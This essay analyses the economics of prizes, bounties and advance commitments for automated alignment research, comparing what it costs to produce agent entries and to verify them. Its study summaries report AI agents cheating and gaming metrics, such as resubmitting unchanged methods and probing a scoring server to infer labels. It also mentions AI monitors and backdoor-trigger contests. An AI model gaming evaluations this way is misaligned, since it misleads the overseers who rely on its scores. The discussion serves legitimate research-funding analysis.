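# Prizes, Bounties and Advance Commitments for Automated Alignment Research

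## Ways of paying for research, and what automated alignment research is

Prizes, bounties and advance purchase commitments pay for research by its results. The funder promises money, and only people who deliver something collect it. With grants and salaries, the funder pays first and loses the money if the work fails. Governments and philanthropists have offered prizes for centuries, mostly for machines, medicines and mathematics. AI alignment research is a newer candidate for such funding, and a more difficult one, because AI agents now do part of the work cheaply while people still have to check whether the results are good.

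### Alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. For example, researchers look for training methods that make a language model less likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy) or comply with a harmful request that someone has disguised in a prompt (a jailbreak). Measuring alignment is harder because, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a network's internal activity. They then have to judge how far good results on these stand-ins carry over to the real system.

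AI companies pay for some of this research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects competition to fund any safety work that also improves the product. For example, a firm that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would win customers. The funding gap is in exploratory research. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one firm's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, and often non-excludable, meaning that the discoverer cannot stop others from using it. Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economics, that competitive markets may supply too little of anything with both properties. A laboratory that found a reliable way to detect deception would pay for the whole search, but its rivals and the public would share the benefit. Firms also have less reason to spend on safety when the damage is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace back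 to them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Nobody has measured how large the shortfall is. Kalil (2006), in *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, cites an estimate that innovators captured only 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, but that covers innovation in general. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses the AI industry directly, looking at a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. The provider profits from making the model safer only through the access fees it can bargain for. Because the customers keep part of the gain, the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The customers themselves, pushed by rivalry, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's analysis covers lower-impact errors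 but not catastrophes. For catastrophic risks, Trout relies on press reports of rushed safety tests and on a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. This is evidence of opinion more than of a measured gap. Still, philanthropic funders find the argument strong enough to act on. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* gives it as the reason for supporting academics and nonprofits in this field.

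### Push funding and pull funding

Economists use "push funding" for money paid before the work is done, and "pull funding" for money paid for results, whether it was promised in advance or awarded afterwards. A push funder has to choose who does the research and usually which approach they take. A pull funder can leave both open, but has to describe success or at least recognise it. Under pull funding, the researcher bears the cost of failure.

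An inducement prize, the most familiar kind of pull funding, is a sum announced in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated target. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for every valid finding or completed task of a stated kind, such as a software company's offer to buy reports of security flaws.

A retroactive prize rewards finished work, with no target announced beforehand. Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* credits a version of the idea to Vitalik Buterin and Optimism, a company built around the Ethereum blockchain, and justifies it on the grounds that people are often much surer of a project's value in hindsight. In the form that Gitcoin's *Retroactive funding* describes, a sponsor commits the money first and sets which fields and dates are eligible. Projects then apply with evidence of what they achieved, and evaluators divide the money. Researchers know that funding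 is available but have to guess what will win a share of it.

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidize a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist. In Williams's example, sponsors guarantee a vaccine developer $15 per treatment, up to a maximum number of treatments, if the vaccine meets a technical specification and poor countries want it enough to pay around $1 each, or have someone pay for them. In return, the developer accepts a cap on the long-run price or licenses the technology to other manufacturers. Donors have tried this at scale for pneumococcal vaccines.

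A challenge fund is a pot of money open to competing proposals or entries on a stated problem. Many such funds pay up front, which makes them push funding. A challenge fund is pull funding only if it pays for judged results. Some combine the two. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the evidence on prizes in 2022, found that the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges award grants for selected proposals and in some cases offer more money to projects that turn out well.

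| Instrument | Who bears the risk of failure | What the funder specifies in advance | When money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or salary (push, for comparison) | The funder | The recipient and the scope of work | Before or during the work |
| Inducement prize | Every entrant, losers included | The target, the sum and the rules for judging | After a judge confirms a winner |
| Retroactive prize | The researcher, who may also succeed at something the evaluators do not value | At most the pot, the field and the dates | After the work is finished, often once its use is visible |
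| Bounty | Each submitter, one submission at a time | The kind of finding, the price and the test of validity | On each accepted finding |
| Advance market commitment | The developer, until the product exists and buyers want it | The specification, the price or top-up and the maximum quantity | Unit by unit, as buyers order |
| Prize-paying challenge fund | The entrants, less any payments for early stages | The problem, the pot and the stages | After each judged stage, or at the end |

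### When paying for results suits the problem

In 1919 the hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Conventional wisdom held that the crossing needed a heavy plane with several engines and a large crew. Charles Lindbergh made it in 1927, alone, in a plane with one engine. Kalil tells the story to show the value of leaving the method open, since a grant committee might well have backed the heavy planes. The result was also easy to verify without an expert panel.

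That case met all the usual conditions for a prize. First, the funder could not have predicted the winner. Delaney (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, observes that a funder who can predict the winner might as well fund that candidate from the start. Often the funder cannot, because applicants know things about their own prospects that they cannot credibly convey. Second, success was easy to verify. Delaney contrasts mathematical proofs, which are far easier to check than to find, with policy work, where deciding that an idea is good can be harder than having it. Third, the entrants could fund their own work. Kalil's counterexample is a prize for a breakthrough in high-energy physics, which would achieve nothing if physicists first had to raise billions of dollars for a particle accelerator.

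These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. Rethink Priorities traced them mostly to rules of thumb in the policy literature and reported relatively low confidence in its own account of when prizes work. The economic historian Zorina Khan, in *Inventing Prizes*, thinks the famous historical prizes may be misleading case studies.

Prizes also have well-known drawbacks. Several teams may spend money on the same intermediate steps, and only the winner gets any of it back. Rethink Priorities guesses that the average large inducement prize attracts two to ten times its cash value in private spending. That looks like a bargain for the funder, but Khan objects that society pays for the losers' efforts too. Rethink Priorities replies that losers learn things and sometimes sell what they built. Williams adds that wasteful races also occur without prizes, and that a funder may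 want several parallel attempts at an important problem.

The secrecy that prizes encourage is harder to defend. A team hoping to win has a reason to hide early results, failed approaches and tools from its rivals, and in a young field those may be more useful than the winning entry. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results or promising failures, on the condition that teams share them. A large prize can also draw people away from more important work, and a badly written target will attract entries that satisfy its wording but not its purpose.

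For these reasons, even advocates of prizes make modest claims for them. Kalil proposes a large expansion of government prizes but writes that they should not be the preferred tool in most circumstances. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a literature review from an organisation that runs prizes, finds wide agreement that prizes complement other funding rather than replace it.

### What an automated alignment researcher does

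An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. Such experiments are only part of alignment work, which Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides into empirical research, which runs experiments towards a given aim; conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it; and the direct work of making a particular system better aligned. Current agents are best suited to empirical research. Cotton-Barratt classes choosing the measure as conceptual work and considers it harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress.

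Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe one such system closely enough to follow a run from beginning to end. The experimenters choose a failure, for instance deception, along with a small open model that exhibits it and three to five benchmarks (standard test sets) that measure it. They hold back one further benchmark that the agents never see. Four agents then survey the literature and write a shared summary. Five researcher agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, take over from there, and each repeats the same cycle:

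1. The agent reads the survey and the leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes up its top choice as a short paper without results. The system freezes the text at this point, so the agent cannot change its rationale to fit the score.
3. Two monitors, themselves AI models, review the proposal. One rejects code that uses benchmark data or borrows answers from a stronger model. The other rejects a paper that does not match its code.
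4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and disqualifies any method that significantly damages its general abilities.
6. The result goes to the leaderboard and a shared forum, and the agent starts a fresh session with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

The run ends after 48 hours or when scores stop rising. For each benchmark the evaluator computes the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

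closed share = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent gains nothing by doing well on two benchmarks and making no progress on the third.

Chen and colleagues ran the system on ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect performance, and the top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method outscored the best human one, and the agents cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees. The comparison favors the agents because each human had a single attempt, while the agents' figure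 is the best of about 150 noisy scores. After each run, a separate monitor scanned the full record of every attempt. It caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score.

A high score can overstate how well a method works, even here, where verification looks easy because a program could apply existing benchmarks. In the study reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents tried to improve how a strong model learns from a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two, against 23% for two human researchers, but their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Reading the output also takes time. At Arcadia Impact, which runs similar experiments, four to six agents working for about 16 hours produce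 a couple of hundred submissions in dense jargon. One researcher who knew the task well judged that a run had gone smoothly, but had missed an agent gaming the metric. On fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria, Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They compare the human's eventual role to that of a funding body assessing the outputs of a grant.

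Cheap agents make it easier for a funding body to attract entries but more expensive to judge them all. Almost anyone can afford to enter a contest when an attempt costs a few dollars. But if entries rise tenfold and each still takes an expert the same time to check, the cost of checking also rises tenfold. The funder pays to check failed entries too, although pull funding was supposed to leave the cost of failure with the entrant. Many of the extra entries may also be near-copies, since Arcadia Impact found that independent reruns converged on the same strategies. Delaney suggests that waiting may help, because more advanced AI may later do much of the judging, though that judging would have to be trustworthy. It is unclear whether pull funding would work better or worse overall if candidate results became cheap to produce but not to verify.

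## Deciding whether to pay for results or for effort

A funder choosing between push and pull funding needs to know the cost of producing a candidate result and the cost of checking whether it is sound. Two teams have published enough detail to estimate the production cost for automated alignment research. There is less evidence on the cost of checking, and the best of it comes from mathematics.

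### What an attempt costs

Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures gives the lowest figures. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working the full 48 hours would have cost about $960. On nine of the ten failures, the agents tried 151 to 221 methods, or roughly $4 to $6 in fees per method. On the tenth, reward hacking, they needed only 44 methods to close 96% of the gap.

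The $4 excludes the hardware, an H200 processor that each method used for about half an hour. Assuming an H200 rents for $3 an hour, the hardware for 160 methods adds about $240, bringing the cost of the whole run to about $1,200.

That is also roughly the price of one human idea. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures, and paid them $150 an hour. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, so each idea cost up to $1,200. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours, when five agents would have used about $130 in fees.

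This comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because only the agents could learn from their scores and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's general abilities. One round of feedback might have rescued some of those ideas. The agents also gained from reporting the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all the methods were equally good and each score had independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

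It also matters which humans the agents are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. A prize goes to the best entry, so the smaller difference is the relevant one for a funder.

The stronger evidence that the agents found real improvements comes from tests they could not optimise against. Besides the held-out benchmarks, Chen and colleagues ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. They had not used Petri to select any of the methods, and models trained with the chosen methods still did better than the untrained model on almost every failure. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

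*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives a fuller cost that includes computing as well as model fees. In its weak-to-strong experiment, nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, against 23% for two human researchers. The humans spent seven days tuning four published methods. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

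The agents cost about as much in total as the humans, since two people working eight-hour days for a week at $150 an hour would cost $16,800. The agents made much more progress for the money, but on a narrow problem. When Anthropic applied the agents' best method, developed on chat data, to other tasks, it recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best method made coding worse. There was no clear gain on a production model, and Wen and colleagues suspect that their own adaptation was partly to blame.

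### What a check costs

Nobody has published a comparable price for checking alignment research. The closest substitute comes from First Proof (2026), a nonprofit project that tests AI systems on research mathematics. For its third batch, in October 2026, it gave five systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days to grade the anonymised solutions.

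Running the systems was cheap by comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $36 to run on all ten problems and solved seven. ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls AI models many times and checks their work), cost $1,888 and solved nine. A system built on an open-weight model (one anybody can download) cost about $2,000 and solved none. The other two systems solved four and three.

The reviewers' time allows a rough estimate of verification cost. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that one system, Anthropic's Siege, declined to answer five problems, which leaves about 45 solutions to grade. Thirty people working two eight-hour days put in 480 hours, or about 11 hours per solution, split among two or three referees. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid, that is about $1,600 per solution. This estimate could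 be well off. It leaves out travel and the editors' work, and it includes time reviewers spent grading the writing and citations.

The same arithmetic gives a similar result for the previous batch, partly because its format was so similar. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 referees grading 39 solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting, which works out to about 12 hours, or $1,850, per solution.

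A GPT-6 Astra solution cost $3.60 to produce and more than 400 times as much to check. When humans do the mathematics, finding a proof costs more than checking it. One problem in the second batch had taken its three authors four to five weeks to solve, far longer than a few referees need to read the proof. With AI entrants, proofs are no longer cheaper to check than to find, unless a computer checks them.

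AI solutions can be hard to check partly because of how they are written. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions tended to cover routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, and sometimes cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings, according to Harvard FAS.

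Lighter judging costs far less. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging a three-day AI safety contest that drew 234 entries. The organisers expected judges to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written feedback, which would cost $50 to $75 per report at the same hourly rate. Half an hour is enough to form an opinion of a report but not to rerun its experiments. Schipper also found it harder to keep a constant standard than to read carefully, and caught a slip of three quarters of a grade in the scores.

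Alignment methods probably fall between these two cases. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. That is consistent with a verification cost well below the $1,200 for a human idea but well above the few dollars for an agent's idea. The calculations below assume that verification costs $300, or two hours of an expert's time.

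### What happens when anyone can enter

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, connects the two prices. A funder offers a prize *V*. Each entry costs *c* to produce, and anyone may enter. With *n* equally good entries, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning, so it is worth *V*/*n* to the person who made it. People keep entering as long as that is more than *c*. Entry therefore stops at

*n* = *V* ÷ *c*

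The funder pays the prize, plus a verification cost *v* for every entry:

total = *V* + *nv* = *V*(1 + *v*/*c*)

For example, a prize might be $50,000 and verification might cost $300. An entry costs $1,200 to produce if a human works on it for eight hours at $150 an hour, and $32 in fees if an agent works on it for the same time.

| | Human entries, *c* = $1,200 | Agent entries, *c* = $32 | Agent entries, *v* near zero | Agent entries, entrants pay *v* |
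|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 42 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 150 |
| Cost of checking | $12,500 | $469,000 | Near zero | $45,000, paid by entrants |
| Funder's bill if someone wins | $62,500 | $519,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Funder's bill if nobody wins | $12,500 | $469,000 | Near zero | Nothing |

The main problem, shown in the last row, is that a failed contest can cost the funder $469,000 when agents are cheap and checking is expensive. With human entrants, a failed contest costs $12,500, so the funder pays for little except success. A larger prize makes the problem worse because it attracts proportionally more entries.

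The figures depend heavily on the inputs. At Wen and colleagues' $22 an hour, an eight-hour entry costs $176, which reduces the number of entries to 284 and the cost of checking them to $85,000. Checking the $32 entries costs about $98,000 if 25 minutes of judging is enough, but $2.5 million if they need the scrutiny that First Proof gave its proofs. In each case, the ratio *v*/*c* determines whether most of the funder's money goes to research or to judging.

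Free entry is also an extreme assumption. Many people who could enter will never hear of the contest, and those who do may expect too many rivals or doubt that anybody can win. If entrants think the prize has only an even chance of being paid, half as many enter. But there can be more entries than interested people, because one person with a script can submit hundreds.

The funder can reduce the total cost in three ways. The first is to make checking nearly free, as in the third column. This usually requires a large upfront cost to build the test. Before Chen and colleagues admitted a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. Once they had a set of benchmarks, a program could score every method. In the $32 case, a fully reliable automatic test would be worth up to $469,000 to the funder, which is a generous budget for building one. Some alignment questions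 have no such test, however much the funder spends, because experts disagree about what a good answer is.

Computer-checked proofs come close to this ideal. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each to produce. Of these, 42% came with complete certificates in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement of each certified result matches the original problem, but doesn't have to follow the argument. The other 216 or so need human referees, who would cost about $345,000 at First Proof's estimate of $1,600 per result. That is near the top of the range for producing the entire collection. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

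The second way is to charge for the check. If each entrant pays *v* as a deposit, an entry costs them *c* + *v*, and entry stops at *V* ÷ (*c* + *v*), or about 150 entries. The funder's bill returns to $50,000. Deposits have practical drawbacks, including shutting out people with good ideas but no cash. Negative scoring is a milder version. First Proof's third batch deducted points for wrong answers and gave zero for no answer, so a system did better by not answering when it was probably wrong. Siege's five abstentions saved the reviewers about 55 hours, by the estimate above.

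The third way is to stop checking early. If the prize goes to the first valid entry, the judges can check entries in order of arrival and stop at the first one that passes. If one entry in a hundred is sound and the judges make no mistakes, they would check 100 entries on average, at a cost of $30,000, however many more had been submitted. A prize for the best entry does not allow this, because the judges have to compare them all. But paying for the first valid entry rewards haste, and it depends even more on the judges being right.

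### When judges make mistakes

Suppose that a share *p* of entries is sound. The judges pass a share *s* of the sound ones and, wrongly, a share *f* of the unsound ones. That last number is the false acceptance rate. Among the entries that pass, the share that is really sound is

*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 1% of entries are sound, and a judge accepts 90% of the sound entries and rejects 95% of the unsound ones, only 15% of accepted entries will be sound. In the contest with 1,560 agent entries, about 16 would be sound, and the judge would accept 14 of them along with 77 unsound ones. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the sound share of accepted entries to 90%.

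| Share of entries that are sound | Accepted entries that are sound, at 5% false acceptance | At 0.1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

The right row depends on the problem and on who enters. In First Proof's third batch, 23 of roughly 45 submitted solutions were correct, but First Proof had chosen problems with known answers and tested only five systems. Success rates on open problems are lower. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem to attempt 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and the best system solved 3%. OpenAI's October results amount to about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed to its model. No one has estimated the share for an open alignment contest. Cheap entry probably lowers it, because someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success has no reason to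 stay out when an attempt costs a few dollars.

A low false acceptance rate is expensive both to reach and to demonstrate. A funder who wants to show with 95% confidence that its judges pass fewer than one in 1,000 unsound entries would need them to reject about 3,000 known bad entries in a row. At $300 an entry, that would cost $900,000. Checking an automatic test the same way costs very little, if somebody can supply the bad entries.

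The bad entries would also need to resemble real ones. AI errors are often unlike human errors, so a judge's record with human work may not predict how well the judge catches AI errors. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, one mathematician complains that models make crucial mistakes deep in tedious calculations, where a reader can easily miss them.

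Automatic tests can also accept work they should reject. When Chen and colleagues checked for damage to general abilities, they used 200 to 300 questions per test, so the check could catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods all passed, yet the score for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of those drops could be chance, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged. Detecting drops half as large would take about four times as many questions.

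Entrants can also game the scoring. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues let agents submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some agents worked out the correct label for an individual example by flipping their answer and checking whether the score rose. Others tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Unless the organiser withholds the scores, a contest with 1,560 entrants gives away far more feedback than that, even if each entrant submits only once.

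Combining a cheap test with an expert reading looks more promising. Suppose an automatic screen costs $5 an entry and has the error rates from the first example, passing 90% of sound entries and 5% of unsound ones. It would cut 1,560 entries to about 91 for $7,800. Experts could read those for another $27,000, bringing the total to $35,000 instead of $469,000. If the experts have the same error rates, and their mistakes are independent of the screen's, about 77% of the entries that pass both stages would be sound. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, because an unsound entry may pass the screen by being persuasive, and persuasive errors are the most likely to fool the experts too.

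### Why not rent the agents?

One objection to running a contest at all is that if entrants use agents anyone can rent, the funder can rent them too. The funder would then decide how many attempts to run and how many to check. Chen and colleagues and Wen and colleagues have both published their code, so the funder could start with the same tools.

The model makes the objection precise. In-house, each sound result that passes the judges costs, on average,

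(*c* + *v*) ÷ *ps*

which is $332 ÷ 0.009, or about $36,900. The open contest costs $519,000 and yields about 14 such results, which is also about $36,900 each. The figures agree because free entry pushes the entrants' expected profit down to zero, so the prize only just covers what they spend. The contest is no worse value per result. But the funder has to buy all 14 at once, when it may have wanted only one. A funder running its own agents can stop after the first success, or when the money for checking runs out.

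Under this formula, checking makes up $300 of the $332 cost per sound result, so even if entrants produced work for free, the cost would fall by only a tenth. Doubling the share of entries that are sound would halve the cost. An outside entrant is therefore useful mainly if it is right more often than the funder's own agents.

The evidence is mixed on whether better ideas help agents to be right more often. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from human researchers' ideas performed about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Wen and colleagues had found that vaguer guidance did help. They suggested a different broad direction to each of nine agents, such as reweighting the data, and these agents improved much faster than a group without suggestions, which soon settled on a few similar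 approaches. Variety seems to have mattered more than the quality of any one suggestion. A funder can write a list of broad directions in an afternoon, without holding a contest.

The agents' tendency to converge on similar methods also weakens the case for a large field. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one well-known paper. The funder can address this in-house, too. Chen and colleagues let agents proceed only with methods that an AI judge rated novel enough. The winning methods became more original and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, one winning method did much better and the other did worse.

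Tooling is a stronger argument for outsiders. In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), three of the five systems used GPT-6 Astra. On its own, Astra solved seven problems. ProofCouncil, which combined it with several other models, solved nine, while MerLean, a third system, solved only four. Tools can evidently improve on the underlying model or make it perform worse. A prize makes sense in this situation because a funder would have trouble predicting which tools will help.

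The case for good tools is even stronger once verification costs are included. Counting only running costs, GPT-6 Astra produced correct solutions for about $5 each and ProofCouncil for about $210. Adding the estimated $1,600 for checking each submission, right or wrong, raises the cost per correct solution to about $2,290 for GPT-6 Astra and $1,990 for ProofCouncil. ProofCouncil was 52 times as expensive to run, but it comes out slightly cheaper overall because fewer of its submissions were wrong. The difference of two problems out of ten could easily be luck, but when checking dominates the cost, a funder should still want entrants to spend more on each entry.

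Paying by results also shifts risk to entrants, which is the traditional reason for doing it. This benefits the funder little when an entry costs $32, because checking each losing entry costs the funder nearly ten times as much. It benefits the funder more when attempts are expensive. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time, so studying them could take many long runs. If one attempt costs $50,000 and a check costs $300, the traditional argument for prizes applies almost unchanged.

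Some work is closed to outsiders. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, against 72% for the released model. Only Anthropic could have run that experiment, so an open contest for such work would have no entrants. An outside funder could instead pay Anthropic to do more of it, or pay for public tests that Anthropic might use.

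Renting agents is a better default than a contest for a funder with competent staff when attempts are cheap but checking them is expensive. A contest becomes attractive if an automatic test makes checking cheap, if attempts are expensive, or if the funder has reason to think outsiders have much better tools. A foundation with nobody who can run the agents might still prefer a contest, but it would need experts to judge the entries, who could probably supervise a contractor instead.

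Some of the most useful spending may be on building evaluations, rather than on entrants or agents. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Benchmarks are slow to build, and their quality is hard to judge until others have used them, so the work suits a grant or a salary. A funder could pay for a benchmark up front and then offer a prize for the best score on it.

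### Fewer entrants who try harder

The entry model assumes that every entrant spends the same fixed amount, but economists who study research contests usually assume that entrants choose how hard to work. In the literature Rethink Priorities reviewed, having fewer entrants leads each to put in more effort, because each has a better chance of winning, but it also makes an exceptionally good solution less likely.

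The model in Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) fits automated research surprisingly well. Firms pay for one attempt after another, and each submits its best. With more rivals, each firm is less likely to win and gives up sooner, so the sponsor does better by limiting entry than by opening the contest to everyone. Che and Gale's *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (2003) goes further and finds that a sponsor should often invite only two contestants. In both papers the sponsor can see the quality of each entry for free. If verifying entries costs money, the case for a small field is stronger.

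Figures from the agent studies suggest that the cost of checking entries could depend heavily on how much each entrant spends. A full run by Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $1,200 and compared around 150 methods. A $50,000 prize would support 42 entrants working at that level, and checking one entry from each would cost $12,500. If entrants instead made eight-hour, $32 efforts, there would be 1,560 entries, and checking them would cost $469,000. Entrants would spend $50,000 on research in both cases, but the 42 larger entrants would discard most of the weak methods before submitting.

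One drawback is that an entrant who submits the best of 150 attempts is selecting partly for luck, so its reported score will be inflated, as the agents' scores were. The funder needs a held-out test or fresh data to find out how much of the gain is real, but it only has to run that test 42 times.

The remaining argument for a large field is that someone unexpected may have the winning idea, but it is weaker when most entrants use the same few models. A funder inviting a few teams would do well to choose ones that work differently, since Rethink Priorities also found that diverse participants seem to help.

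A funder can also pay for both effort and results. *Incentivizing R&D: Prize or Subsidies?* (Fu, Lu and Lu, 2012) treats prizes and research subsidies as two uses of a single budget. With $50,000, for example, a funder could pay ten teams $1,200 each to cover a full run, spend $3,000 on checking their entries, and offer a $35,000 prize. The teams would risk little money but have a strong reason to do well, and the funder would know its maximum bill in advance.

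The difficulty is choosing the ten teams. If the funder invites written proposals, agents can write those cheaply too. At 25 minutes each, reading 1,560 proposals would cost about $98,000, nearly twice the budget for the contest. The funder would have to choose teams based on something that takes longer to produce, such as a record of results that other people have reproduced.

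## Writing a target that can be checked

A funder has to write down what will win, whether it invites ten teams or opens a contest to everyone. The wording largely determines how much work it takes to verify entries. A program can check entries if the target is "reduce this model's sycophancy score without damaging its other abilities", but an expert has to read every entry if the target is "make an important contribution to our understanding of deception".

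Bowkis and colleagues use the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if it has clear success criteria and experts reliably agree on the answers, and fuzzy if it lacks such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, but almost anyone can spot one in a photograph. The main problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, because a prize for one could go to the wrong entry even if the judges were careful and agreed with each other.

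### Four kinds of target

The table lists four kinds of target, roughly from the cheapest to judge to the most expensive.

| Target | An alignment problem that fits | What the funder pays for once | What it takes to check each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal theorem with a machine-checked proof | Proving that a class of programs can be defended against backdoors | Writing the formal statement and having experts review it | A little computing |
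| A score on a held-out test | Making a model less sycophantic | Building and validating the test | Computing, including any training the organiser has to repeat |
| A hidden fact that proves itself once found | Finding a secret trigger that someone trained into a model | Planting the flaw and making sure it is hard to find | Trying out the answer |
| A contribution that experts judge | Identifying a new way in which advanced AI could go wrong | Recruiting and briefing the judges | From half an hour to many hours of expert time |

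**Theorems.** *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists, as an example of formal alignment work, an attempt by Paul Christiano and colleagues to define when a program can be defended against backdoors. In their game, an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on one secret input, the trigger, but works normally almost everywhere else. The defender sees an input and must decide whether it is the trigger. A class of functions is defendable if the defender succeeds often enough. A funder could write this definition in Lean and offer a prize for proving that another class is defendable.

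A proof would not show whether the game resembles the real problem. In the game, the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, while a real attacker could pick a convenient one. Carlsmith counts the search for such definitions as conceptual research, which experiments and proofs cannot settle.

Entrants could also exploit a badly written statement. If its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the proof checker will accept a worthless proof. Before announcing the prize, the funder should test the definition on a class known to be defendable and a class known not to be. Experts then have to review the statement only once, however many proofs arrive.

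A held-out score suits a failure that researchers can already measure, like the ten that Chen and colleagues studied. It leaves out failures that nobody has noticed, since those have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies for a deployed model's behavior, and that they did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

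A high score may have little to do with better alignment. For example, a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. TruthfulQA, an early benchmark of whether models repeat common misconceptions, was built to favour questions that GPT-3 got wrong, which made it harder for GPT-3 than for other models. An entrant could have beaten GPT-3's score by switching to a different model that was no more truthful in general.

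**Hidden facts.** The organiser trains a model to have a secret flaw and challenges entrants to find it. Delaney cites a $50,000 competition, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to find the trigger in a backdoored model. Anyone can check a proposed trigger by typing it in and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A secret goal is harder to check, because someone may have to decide whether an entrant's description of it is close enough.

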